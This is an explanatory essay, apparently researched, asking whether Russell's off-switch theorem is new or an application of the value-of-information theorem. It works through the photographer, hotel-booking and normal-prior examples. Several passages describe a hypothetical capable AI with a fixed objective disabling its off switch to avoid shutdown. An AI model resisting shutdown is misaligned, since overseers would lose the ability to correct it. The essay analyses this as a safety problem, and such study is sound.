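# Is a machine's incentive to defer to humans new, or an application of the value of information?

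## What does Russell claim, and what is the value of information?

A machine has an incentive to defer when it expects better results from letting a person approve or veto its plan than from either carrying out the plan or dropping it without asking. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that machines will have this incentive if their builders leave them uncertain about what people want. This argument is central to his proposal for keeping control of machines more capable than their makers.

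A machine's incentive to defer to humans also resembles a much older result. From 1931 onwards, logicians and statisticians published several versions of a proof that a free observation never lowers the expected value of a decision. How much an observation is worth to someone with a choice to make is called its value of information. A machine that asks before it acts seems only to be collecting a free observation, so its incentive to defer may be an application of the old theorem rather than a discovery.

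### The three principles and the off switch

Russell (2019) starts from a worry about fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes what he calls the standard model of the field, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. If the objective is to fetch the coffee, a machine capable enough to foresee consequences will work out that it cannot fetch anything once somebody has switched it off. It will therefore plan to disable the switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies if the objective is to cure cancer or to calculate the digits of pi.

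This matters more because people are not good at stating objectives. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. While machines were weak, a badly stated objective did little harm, because the owner could switch the machine off, correct the objective and start again. A capable machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to stop the owner from doing this.

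Russell's answer is three principles, which he offers to guide researchers, not as laws for machines to obey. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Everything it learns about them ultimately comes from human behavior. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly, to cover everything that could affect a person's choice between two entire future lives if she were shown a film of each.

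Russell's argument depends mostly on the second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective. An uncertain machine can treat people shouting at it to stop as evidence that its plan is a bad one, whereas a machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to listen, because the shouting can't tell it anything new about that objective.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turns this into a small formal model. It is a game in the technical sense that the outcome depends on the choices of more than one party. The machine has a plan but does not know how much good or harm it would do the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets the plan go ahead or switches the machine off. Both parties aim only to benefit her, but only she knows how much the plan is worth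 to her.

Suppose that she always rules in her own interest. If she lets the plan go ahead, it was good for her, and the machine gets to carry it out. If she stops it, it was bad for her, and a machine that counts only her benefit has lost nothing. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks both verdicts are possible. The perfectly rational human is an idealization. Russell compares her to the perfectly rigid beam of structural engineering, and adds that the assumption about humans is probably the worse of the two.

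Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information has non-negative expected value. Russell, in an endnote to the book, calls the result "a direct analog" of that theorem. How much of the result is new depends on what the old theorem covers.

### A photographer and the weather

In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson described a case simple enough to illustrate the whole theory. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town the next day to take pictures that need fine weather. The case has no figures, so suppose a fine day in the town is worth 100 to him after expenses, a wet day costs him 60 in fares and wasted time, and staying at home brings him 0.

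Decision theorists call the options he controls, going and staying, his *acts*, and the conditions he doesn't control, fine weather and rain, the *states* of the world. The numbers 100, −60 and 0 are *utilities*, which measure how much he wants each outcome. His *prior* is the probability he gives fine weather before hearing any forecast, which is 0.6. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. For going, that is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−60) = 36. Staying has an expected utility of 0, so he goes.

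Maximizing expected utility means choosing by an average that no single decision will deliver. The usual justification comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, who proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts obey a few rules of coherence, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with some definite set of probabilities and some scale of utilities. Whether the rules bind a rational person has long been disputed. The classical theorem on the value of information takes them as given.

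Suppose the photographer can find out for certain, for free, what the weather will be before he decides. This is called *perfect information*. He goes if it will be fine, getting 100, and stays if it will rain, getting 0. Before he finds out, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, compared with 36 if he had to choose without the information. The information is therefore worth 24, all of it from staying on wet Sundays when he would otherwise have gone (0.4 × 60 = 24).

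Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, which makes them *noisy signals*. Suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever weather is on the way. The photographer revises his probabilities by Bayes' rule, a step philosophers call *conditionalization*. The probability of fine weather with a forecast of fine weather is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of rain with a forecast of fine weather is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. After a forecast of fine weather, the chance of fine weather is therefore 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 per cent, and going has an expected utility of about 77, so he goes. After a forecast of rain, the chance of fine weather is 27 per cent and going has an expected utility of about −16, so he stays at home. Forecasts of fine weather arrive 56 per cent of the time, so his expected utility before he hears the forecast is 43.2. The value of the forecast is 7.2, the amount by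 which this exceeds his expected utility without a forecast.

That figure is the net of gains and losses. On 32 per cent of Sundays, the forecast correctly keeps him at home and saves him 60. On another 12 per cent, it keeps him at home on a fine day and leaves him 100 worse off. The forecast makes him better off on average, but not every Sunday.

A forecast that is right only 65 per cent of the time, however, is worth nothing to him. When it is for rain, the chance of fine weather falls from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, so he has learned something about the weather. But going still has an expected utility of about 11, which is more than staying offers, so he goes whatever the forecast is. With these stakes, any forecast with an accuracy below about 71 per cent is useless to him.

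| Forecast | Chance of fine weather after a forecast of rain | What he then does | Expected utility beforehand | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36 | – |
| Right 65% of the time | 45% | Goes anyway | 36 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 27% | Stays | 43.2 | 7.2 |
| Always right | 0% | Stays | 60 | 24 |

### The theorem and its proof

None of the values in the last column is negative, and by the theorem none ever could be. The short proof here follows Skyrms (1990), *The Value of Knowledge*, with simpler notation.

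Write P(s) for the prior probability of a state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of doing act a in that state. Write P(e | s) for the probability that the observation has the result e if s is the true state. The sign Σ means "add up over", and max means "take the largest value among". Somebody who chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility and can expect

Now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

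Somebody who observes first will get some result e, replace P(s) with the revised probability P(s | e), and pick whichever act is then best. Since the result is still unknown, the value of this plan is an average over the possible results:

Later = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

Bayes' rule gives P(e) P(s | e) = P(s) P(e | s), because each side is the probability that s is true and e turns up. Multiplying the worth of every act by the same positive number P(e) does not change which act is best, so P(e) can move inside the maximum. The formula becomes

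Later = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e), where g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s).

The quantity g(a, e) is the part of an act's expected utility that comes from the cases in which e turns up. With the 80 per cent forecast, going contributes 43.2 from the cases with a forecast of fine weather and −7.2 from the cases with a forecast of rain. The two parts add up to 36, the expected utility of going with no forecast at all. This holds in general: some result always turns up, so adding g(a, e) over all the results gives back the ordinary expected utility of the act. Hence

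Now = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

The two formulas contain the same numbers and differ only in the order of adding and maximizing. Let b be the act that is best now. For any result e, the best act given e is at least as good as b, so maxₐ g(a, e) is at least g(b, e). Adding this up over all the results gives Later on the left and Now on the right, so Later is at least as large as Now.

For the photographer, the maxima are 43.2 for going after a forecast of fine weather and 0 for staying after a forecast of rain. If he must choose before seeing the forecast, going gives him 43.2 − 7.2 = 36 and staying gives him 0 + 0 = 0.

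A person who observes first can always ignore the result and do b, which yields exactly what choosing now would have yielded. If the result makes another act better, they can do that instead and gain. The guarantee depends entirely on their freedom to ignore the result.

The proof also shows that information is worthless if one act is best after every possible result, since the two sides are then equal. Going was such an act with the 65 per cent forecast. Torsell's statement of the condition is slightly too strict, because it requires the whole set of best acts to be the same after every result. It is enough for one act to be in all the sets, which matters when acts tie for best. A person who already knows the result is a special case, because only one result is then possible.

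Skyrms also gives a geometrical version, which is easier to remember. A curve shows the expected utility of the photographer's best choice at each probability of fine weather. It is flat at 0 up to a probability of 0.375, where he stays at home, and then rises in a straight line to 100. It is *convex* because it bends only upwards. A forecast splits his present probability of 0.6 into two possible later ones that average out at 0.6. If a straight line joins the points on the curve at those two probabilities, its height at 0.6 is the value of choosing later. Because the curve is convex, the line cannot pass below it. With the 80 per cent forecast, the two points are at 0.27 and 0.86, on either side of the bend, and the line is 7.2 above the curve at 0.6. With the 65 per cent forecast, they are at 0.45 and 0.74, both on the rising straight section, so the line coincides with the curve.

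### Who proved it

Hosiasson's 1931 paper was an early published version of the argument, and later writers on the subject mostly overlooked it. Hosiasson asked why anybody prefers a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is perfectly correct relative to its evidence. This is a different question from whether to look before choosing. John Maynard Keynes had raised her question in 1921 and found it "highly perplexing".

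Hosiasson answered it with a long series of bets. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, blue ones 30 per cent, and the average chance of heads is 50 per cent. A bettor who sees the colour before each toss can bet to suit the coin, and so expects to win at least as much as one who knows only the average. The result has the same mathematical core as the modern theorem but is narrower, since it covers one kind of repeated gamble. It also includes an assumption about frequencies that Torsell finds Hosiasson did not need.

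Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had reached the theorem slightly earlier. He died in January 1930 and left two manuscript pages headed "Weight or the Value of Knowledge", which Skyrms found in an archive in 1986 and which appeared in print in 1990. Ramsey went further than the proof above in one respect, because he considered acts that vary continuously, as if the photographer could choose how many hours to spend in the town and not merely whether to go. The curve then has no straight stretches, and any evidence that shifts the probability even slightly has some value. Relevant information can be worthless to the photographer only because he has so few options.

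Savage proved the theorem independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sampling information in a 1961 textbook, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) also lists David Blackwell (1951) and Ronald Howard (1966) as having proved similar results. Philosophers cite the version in a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised Keynes's question again at a conference ten years earlier. Good remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science at the conference had missed the question's connection with rational choice. Someone there also reported that the astronomer Ernst Öpik had a proof, but Torsell looked for it and found none in print.

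People reached this theorem repeatedly from different directions, several of them without knowing of the others. That is not very surprising, since the proof is short and the question is natural. The group of roboticists, however, already knew the theorem and cited it.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The inequality holds only under certain conditions. These seem safe to assume when the information comes from a weather forecast, but less so when it comes from a person who can switch the machine off.

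The observation has to be free. Any price is subtracted from its value, so the photographer should buy the 80 per cent forecast at 5 but not at 10. Free also means that observing something does not disturb it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but that test used it up.

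The theorem also requires the options to be the same after learning as before. It does not cover a forecast that arrives too late to be useful, after the last train has left. Neth extends the condition to utilities, so learning may change what a person believes but not what she can do or what she wants. A machine's proposal would break this condition if it changed the preferences of the human it was consulting.

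The proof also assumes that the decision maker maximizes expected utility in Savage's sense, in a setting where the states do not depend on the act. After the observation, she must revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule and then take the best act, and she must be certain in advance that she will do so. Skyrms gives two examples of people who lack that certainty. One is a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser, who reasons correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. Either would do well to avoid the experiment. Under some rival theories of rational choice, even a clear-headed person can have reason to refuse free information.

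The theorem holds even when the evidence is not a fact that the observer could state and become certain of. Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms shows that an experience need only shift her probabilities, provided that she regards the coming change as learning. In practice, this means that her present probability for any claim equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards. A hesitation or a tone of voice can therefore count as an observation, which suits Russell's third principle, since human behaviour seldom comes as a list of facts.

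The theorem is also easy to over-read, because "expected" means expected by the person choosing, on her own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the photographer trusts the forecast to be right 80 per cent of the time when it is no better than a coin toss. He will stay at home after every forecast of rain, and his true average will fall from 36 to 18, although by his own calculation he gains 7.2. Hosiasson seems to have seen the difference. She showed that the better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much if probabilities match the actual frequencies of the outcomes. In a second argument she dropped this assumption and showed only that the bettor's *expected* gain is higher.

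### Three senses of "new"

With the theorem in hand, the question about deferring splits up, because three different things might be new.

The first thing that could be new is the off-switch theorem. It would have to establish something about decisions that the inequality between Now and Later does not already imply. Russell and his co-authors claim little novelty here, but "analogous" is a loose word, since two results can be analogous without either following from the other. Only a derivation can show whether the theorem follows from the inequality.

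A new application would need no new mathematics. In most textbook examples, the decision-maker is like the photographer, who knows exactly what he wants but is unsure about the weather, whereas Russell's machine is unsure about the utilities themselves. Russell says that artificial intelligence, control theory, operations research and statistics have a "huge blind spot" about this kind of uncertainty, with some honourable exceptions.

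Russell grants in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that there was a respectable reason to neglect uncertainty about the objective, because it makes no difference if no further evidence about the objective can arrive. The photographer without a forecast can treat the trip as a certain 36 and still make the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, where replacing a spread of possible objectives with their average leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged. The shortcut fails when evidence can still arrive, and a human reaching for the off switch is evidence. If this neglect was an oversight, it was a failure to notice that information about objectives has value, and the historical record can show whether everybody had failed to notice.

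Last, there might be a new kind of behaviour, one that cannot occur when a person consults a forecast and then makes up his own mind. Russell promises something like this when he writes of "qualitatively new modes of behaviour". A forecast does not depend on how the photographer will use it, and he still makes the decision himself. In the off-switch game, the human takes over the decision. In richer games, she also chooses her actions knowing that the machine will use them to infer what she wants.

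## Does the off-switch theorem follow from the classical result?

The off-switch theorem follows from the classical result if the human never makes a mistake about her own interests. The machine's gain from deferring then equals the value of perfect information about whether its plan is good or bad for her. The derivation takes only a few lines, but one step has no counterpart in the classical theorem, and that step depends on the human's reliability.

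### The game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, U is the utility of the machine's plan to the human, compared with doing nothing, and it can be negative. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The table gives the human's payoff for each of the machine's three moves. Acting at once includes disabling the switch and any other way of going ahead without her.

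| The machine's move | Payoff if she would allow the plan | Payoff if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | U | 0 |

Assigning a value of 0 to the outcome with the machine off is only a choice of zero point for the scale. Her ruling makes a difference only in the bottom row.

A rational human, in the sense of the game, allows the plan if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Deferring then pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. With E for the expected value on the machine's own probabilities, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. The deference margin compares deferring with the better of the other two:

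Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

It helps to split the good cases from the bad ones. Let G be the part of the expected utility that comes from cases in which the plan is good for her. Let L be the part that comes from cases in which it is bad, written as a positive number. A machine that acts gets both parts, so E[U] = G − L. A machine that defers gets G and avoids L. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, and the margin over the better alternative is the smaller of the two:

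Δ = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be either. Δ is positive exactly when G and L are both positive, which means that the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. These two results are the two parts of Theorem 1 in the paper.

### A hotel booking

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the example of a machine that works as Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel. It does not know how she would feel about the hotel at that price, and it treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely. The average is 10, so the machine would book the hotel if it had to decide alone.

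If it asks her, there is a 60 per cent chance that she agrees, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than acting without asking. All of that 8 comes from L, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel is bad for her, and in those cases it is worth −20 to her on average, so avoiding them adds 0.4 × 20 = 8.

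Russell also mentions the mirror image, a range from −60 to 40, for which a machine on its own would drop the booking. Deferring is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, compared with 0 for dropping it, so the margin is 8 again. This time, the machine gains because Harriet may want the booking it would otherwise have dropped. The theorem is symmetrical, so a machine has as much reason to ask before giving up a doubtful plan as before carrying one out.

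Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that their reasoning still works if the machine is highly confident that the plan is good. Neth illustrates this by shifting the range up to run from −10 to 90, so that the machine is 90 per cent sure that Harriet will like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The machine should still ask, but it gains only half a point by doing so, and a small penalty for asking or a small chance of a mistaken answer would make booking the better choice.

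### The value of a yes or a no

We can compare this with the classical theorem by treating the machine as the only decision maker. Its acts are going ahead and stopping, and the states of the world are the possible values of U.

The classical theorem applies even though it takes utilities as known and the machine doesn't know U. Russell concedes in an endnote that uncertainty about preferences is formally equivalent to ordinary uncertainty. Instead of being unsure what I like, I can be sure that I like likable things and unsure which things are likable. He calls this a trick, but the proof still holds. The machine knows its objective, Harriet's benefit, as well as the photographer knew his own, but it doesn't know which state it is in. Going ahead has utility u in the state where U = u, and stopping has utility 0 in every state.

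Suppose now that the machine can learn for certain, and for free, whether U is negative before it chooses. Call the two possible results "good" and "bad", with zero counting as good. The proof of the classical theorem used the quantity g(a, e), the part of an act's expected utility that comes from the cases with result e. Here there are four of these:

g(go, good) = G, g(go, bad) = −L,

g(stop, good) = 0, g(stop, bad) = 0.

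A machine that observes first can choose the best act separately for each result, and one that chooses now must pick a single act for both:

Later = max(G, 0) + max(−L, 0) = G,

Now = max(G − L, 0).

The value of the information is G − max(G − L, 0), which is Δ. For the hotel, it is 18 − 10 = 8.

So far, the machine has learned something and then made its own choice, but in the game Harriet makes the choice. If she never errs, this doesn't change the outcome, because she allows the plan in exactly the cases in which a machine that knew the answer would go ahead. The off-switch theorem, which is about deferring, therefore follows from the classical theorem, which is about listening. Neth finds the analogy imperfect at this step, since deferring to a human who errs can lead to a different outcome from listening to her and then choosing.

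In another respect, the off-switch theorem needs weaker assumptions than the general form of the classical result. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off in any single case, not just on average. This holds even if the machine's probabilities are badly wrong and it doesn't revise them by Bayes' rule. The photographer's 80 per cent forecast offered no such guarantee, because it sometimes kept him at home on a fine day, but a perfect forecast would have offered one. The guarantee therefore comes from the human being infallible, and the machine would get the same guarantee by consulting an infallible barometer.

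Harriet's ruling gives the machine perfect information about the sign of U but not about its size. This loses nothing in the game, because a machine with only two acts needs only the sign. It could use the size if it had a third act. Suppose the machine can also book a plain hostel that it knows is worth 20 to Harriet. Without further information, it books the hostel and gets 20. If it first learns whether the hotel is good or bad for her and then chooses freely, it can expect 26. If it learns exactly how much the hotel is worth to her, it can expect 28, because it can then avoid a hotel that is good but worse than the hostel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept their game to a single plan for simplicity and left richer versions to later work.

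### A formula from 1959

The similarity between the two results is easiest to see for a *normal* prior, the bell curve, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use in their illustrations. Suppose the machine's distribution for U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) the area under it to the left of z.

Take the case where μ is positive, so that a machine on its own would act and Δ = L. Put U = μ + σZ, where Z has the standard normal distribution. U is negative when Z is below −μ/σ. Adding up the harm over those cases gives

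L = −∫ (μ + σz) φ(z) dz = −μΦ(−μ/σ) − σ ∫ zφ(z) dz,

with both integrals running over z from minus infinity to −μ/σ. The slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), so the last integral comes to −φ(μ/σ). If μ is negative, then Δ = G, and the same calculation applies with the signs reversed. For any μ, then,

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Decision analysts had known this formula for more than fifty years. In what they call the two-action linear-loss problem, a decision maker must choose between a sure payoff v and a normally distributed risky payoff, and may be able to learn the risky payoff first. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the value of perfect information as σ[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)], where the risky payoff's mean is c standard deviations above v. The part in square brackets is called the unit-normal linear-loss integral.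 When v = 0, the whole formula is identical to the deference margin. Bickel credits the solution to a 1959 book by Robert Schlaifer, who also analysed the problem with Howard Raiffa in their 1961 textbook.

In Bickel's example, an oil company is deciding whether to drill. It values the well at $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and not drilling brings in nothing. Knowing the well's true value before deciding would be worth $3.96 million. By the same calculation, a machine whose plan has a mean value of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 gains 3.96 by deferring to a rational human, even though its uncertainty is about what the human wants rather than about geology.

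The table keeps the mean at 1 and lets the machine become more certain.

| Standard deviation σ | Chance that she stops the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1 | 1.004 | 0.004 |

The margin falls much faster than the standard deviation. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the margin to about a twentieth, because bad cases become both rarer and milder. A machine that keeps learning about Harriet will move down this table, toward a smaller σ and a smaller margin.

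Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the margin and point out that it shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. Decision analysts had already found this, and Bickel cites a 1982 result by Mehrez and Stulman that, if a distribution shifts without changing shape, perfect information is worth most when the decision maker is indifferent between the two acts.

The group also concludes that the more uncertain a machine is, the stronger its incentive to keep the off switch working. This is true for normal priors with a fixed mean, but not in general. Bickel notes that Gould showed in 1974 that a more uncertain prior does not always make information more valuable. The same applies to the off switch. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 200 to Harriet and a 95 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Its average is 10, like the first hotel's, and its standard deviation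 is about 44, compared with the hotel's 29. Yet the machine gains nothing by asking, because asking helps only if the plan's value to her could be either positive or negative, and this plan can't harm her.

Making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants would not help either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a machine for customers with varying tastes, where the machine gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants. Making the machine overestimate the noise increased its incentive to wait. But customers benefited most on average when the machine's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule implied, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of plans the machine could choose from.

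### What the authors presented as their own

*The Off-Switch Game* itself calls the reasoning "exactly analogous" to the classical theorem, and adds that the human's decision in a sense informs the machine about the sign of U, which is the identification made above. Russell's January 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, follow the statement of the theorem with "cf non-negative value of information". Russell and his coauthors also expected the connection to help with a further problem. They thought that a machine that benefits from what the human's behaviour reveals should have no incentive to mislead her about her own preferences, but they left this for future work.

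The observation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present as their own concerns the step before the theorem, the standard argument for replacing uncertain objectives with their average. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of a machine that makes a sequence of choices, the machine collects a reward in each situation it reaches and tries to maximize the expected total. If it is unsure what the rewards are and will never find out, its choices can't depend on the true rewards, and the expected total for any course of action is the sum of the average rewards along the way. A planner can therefore work with the averages, but they point out that this holds only if the machine cannot learn more about its reward, a condition broken by an off switch that a human controls.

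In the hotel example, a machine that uses the average values the booking at 10 and treats that figure as certain, so it expects a rational Harriet to agree. It therefore calculates that asking her is also worth 10, when it is really worth 18. The missing 8 is the deference margin. Averaging first is correct for Now, which is a maximum over averages, but not for Later, which is an average of maxima.

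Besides hiding a gain, the mistake can give the machine an incentive to disable the switch. If the machine treats the booking as certainly worth 10, it must treat any refusal as an error. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance that Harriet will refuse. It then calculates that asking is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 10. The shortcut does no harm if nobody can intervene, but if somebody can, it can lead the machine to avoid asking when it ought to ask.

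The general point would have been familiar to a decision analyst, because decision analysis rests on the difference between choosing now and choosing later. The paper adds the observation that being switched off is a case of choosing later. A machine should treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about its objective, like a forecast, rather than as another hazard that might stop it from finishing.

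### Lightning, and a rival approach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the human with lightning. Suppose the machine can leave itself exposed to lightning, which has a 40 per cent chance of switching it off, and Harriet has no say. The chance of a shutdown is the same as when it asked her about the hotel. But lightning is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one, so waiting for it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 less than booking at once. Waiting for Harriet was worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. A machine that wants to benefit her should therefore protect itself from lightning but not disable her switch.

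If Harriet refused at random, at the same rate, her refusals would lower the expected value by 4. Her actual refusals fall on the bad bookings, which makes them worth 12 more than random ones, so the margin is 12 − 4 = 8. A second theorem in the paper gives the same split for normal priors, including cases where the human errs. With a rational human, its two terms are those in the formula above. The term σφ(μ/σ) is the gain from her deciding on the merits, and |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the loss if shutdowns happened at the same rate but at random.

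The comparison was partly a response to work from 2015, in which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to modify a machine's given objective so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most this work could achieve was a machine that is indifferent to whether its switch works. They argue that this is the expected result if a model treats shutdown as a chance event. Suppose the plan has a known value U and the switch stays unpressed with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth pU, which lies between 0 and U, so it can't beat the better of acting, worth U, and switching off, worth 0. It can tie only if p is 0 or 1 or U is 0.

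An indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken switch, so a positive margin is clearly better than a tie in that respect. The machine with the hotel booking would give up as much as 8 to have a working switch. But indifference does not depend on the machine's opinion of the person at the switch, an advantage the paper does not dwell on. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the decision to defer as depending on how confident the machine is that it will decide well and how confident it is that the human will. Theorem 1 assumes complete confidence in the human. If that confidence drops, the positive margin can become negative, while a truly indifferent machine stays indifferent.

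### "If and only if"

The most sweeping statement of the result is in the introduction to the fourth edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), where Russell and Peter Norvig write that a machine will have a positive incentive to accept shutdown "if and only if" it is unsure what the human's objective is. The proof, in a later chapter, uses the hotel example. The "if" and the "only if" need to be checked separately.

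Inside the model, the "if" half is right when "uncertain" means unsure whether the plan is better or worse for the human than doing nothing, but not when it means any uncertainty about her preferences. If Harriet's value for the hotel could be anywhere from 10 to 90, the machine is very unsure of her preferences but certain that she will say yes, so L and the margin are both 0. In Russell's more careful wording in *Human Compatible*, the machine prefers to let her decide as long as it is not completely certain that it is about to do what she would do herself.

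The "only if" half also holds inside the model. If the machine knows U exactly, a rational human will do what it would have done, so deferring ties with its best alternative. If there is any chance that she will overrule the better choice, deferring is strictly worse (unless U is exactly 0, when the choice makes no difference). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result correctly as a corollary, but the formula in their proof swaps its two cases. As printed, it would give a machine with no uncertainty a positive margin for deferring.

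As a claim about machines in general, the "only if" half is false. A machine whose objective rewards it for being switched off, or heavily penalizes it for resisting, would have a positive incentive to allow shutdown without being uncertain about anything. A machine that serves Harriet and is certain that she enjoys pressing the button for its own sake would also let her press it. The textbook's proof can't rule out such machines, because it covers only those whose single aim is the human's payoff in a game where the switch is valuable only for stopping bad plans. The sentence was presumably meant to apply to machines of that kind, though it has no such restriction.

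A further counterexample, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give in a footnote, keeps the machine's aim exactly as Russell wants it. A machine may know the human's utility function perfectly but lack some fact about the world that she has, and so may choose something she knows to be disastrous. Suppose the machine knows Harriet's tastes in hotels exactly, but only Harriet knows whether there is building work under this hotel's windows. U is then uncertain for the machine, and the whole derivation applies unchanged. The machine should ask her for the same reason that the photographer should look at a free forecast. The theorem requires that the machine be unsure how good its plan is for Harriet and that Harriet know, but the machine's doubt can be about either her preferences or the hotel.

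## Had anyone already applied value-of-information reasoning to unknown preferences?

By 2000, researchers had written programs that calculated the value of asking a person about her preferences before choosing for her. One program also asked permission before it acted, and did not proceed if the user refused. But none of these programs could prevent the user from stopping it, so nobody had to ask whether a program would gain by preventing that.

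In the off-switch game, the machine is unsure what the person wants, it chooses whether to consult her, and she can stop it. Some earlier works have only one or two of these features, but a scheduling assistant from 1999 has all three. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, however, the assistant does not have the option of disabling the switch.

### Learning one's own tastes

The oldest of these works is the theory of *adaptive utility*, which Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed in the 1970s for people who are unsure of their own preferences and learn about them from experience. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) treats trying out different brands as an investment in information about one's own tastes.

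Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a woman choosing fruit for lunch, who has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 1.5 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0.5. The banana is worth 0.9 on average, so if she is buying only one lunch, she should choose the apple. If she is buying two, and eating one banana is enough to show her how much she likes them, she should start with the banana. Her first lunch is then worth 0.1 less on average than if she had chosen the apple, but at the second she can pick whichever fruit she prefers, which is worth 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 on average instead of 1.

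The extra 0.2 is a value of information in the classical sense, although the unknown fact is her own taste. Houlding gives the general formula, which is the same difference between Later and Now as in the classical theorem.

Houlding also notes that replacing uncertain preferences with their average is safe for a single decision but can lead to the wrong choice in a series of decisions. In one example, someone has three chances to replace an unreliable machine and cannot undo the replacement. If she treats her average preferences as fixed, she should replace it at once, for an expected utility of −1.5. But keeping the machine would teach her about her preferences, and when she accounts for that, keeping it for now is worth −1.42, so she should wait.

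Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the same point eight years later. In their version, the machine learns from a human's decision whether to switch it off. In adaptive utility, the person who is unsure of her preferences also makes all the decisions, so there is no second party to learn from.

### Which question to ask

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that advises a pregnant woman on whether to have a prenatal test, which can detect Down's syndrome but carries a risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about each of these outcomes. Asking her about every possible outcome would take too long, so the program starts with a prior distribution over her utilities, estimated from other women's answers.

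It then repeats a short cycle. It finds the best strategy on its current probabilities and estimates how much the woman stands to lose if it stops there. If the expected loss is above a preset threshold, it asks her the question with the highest value of information, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and starts again. Each question establishes whether her utility for some outcome is above or below a chosen level. The value of a question is

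P(yes) × (best expected utility after a yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after a no) − (best expected utility now).

We can apply this rule to Harriet's hotel, where every value from −40 to 60 was equally likely and booking without asking was worth 10.

| Question to Harriet | Chance of a yes | Expected utility if the machine asks first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hotel worth at least −20 to you? | 80% | 16 | 6 |
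| Is it worth at least 0? | 60% | 18 | 8 |
| Is it worth at least 20? | 40% | 16 | 6 |
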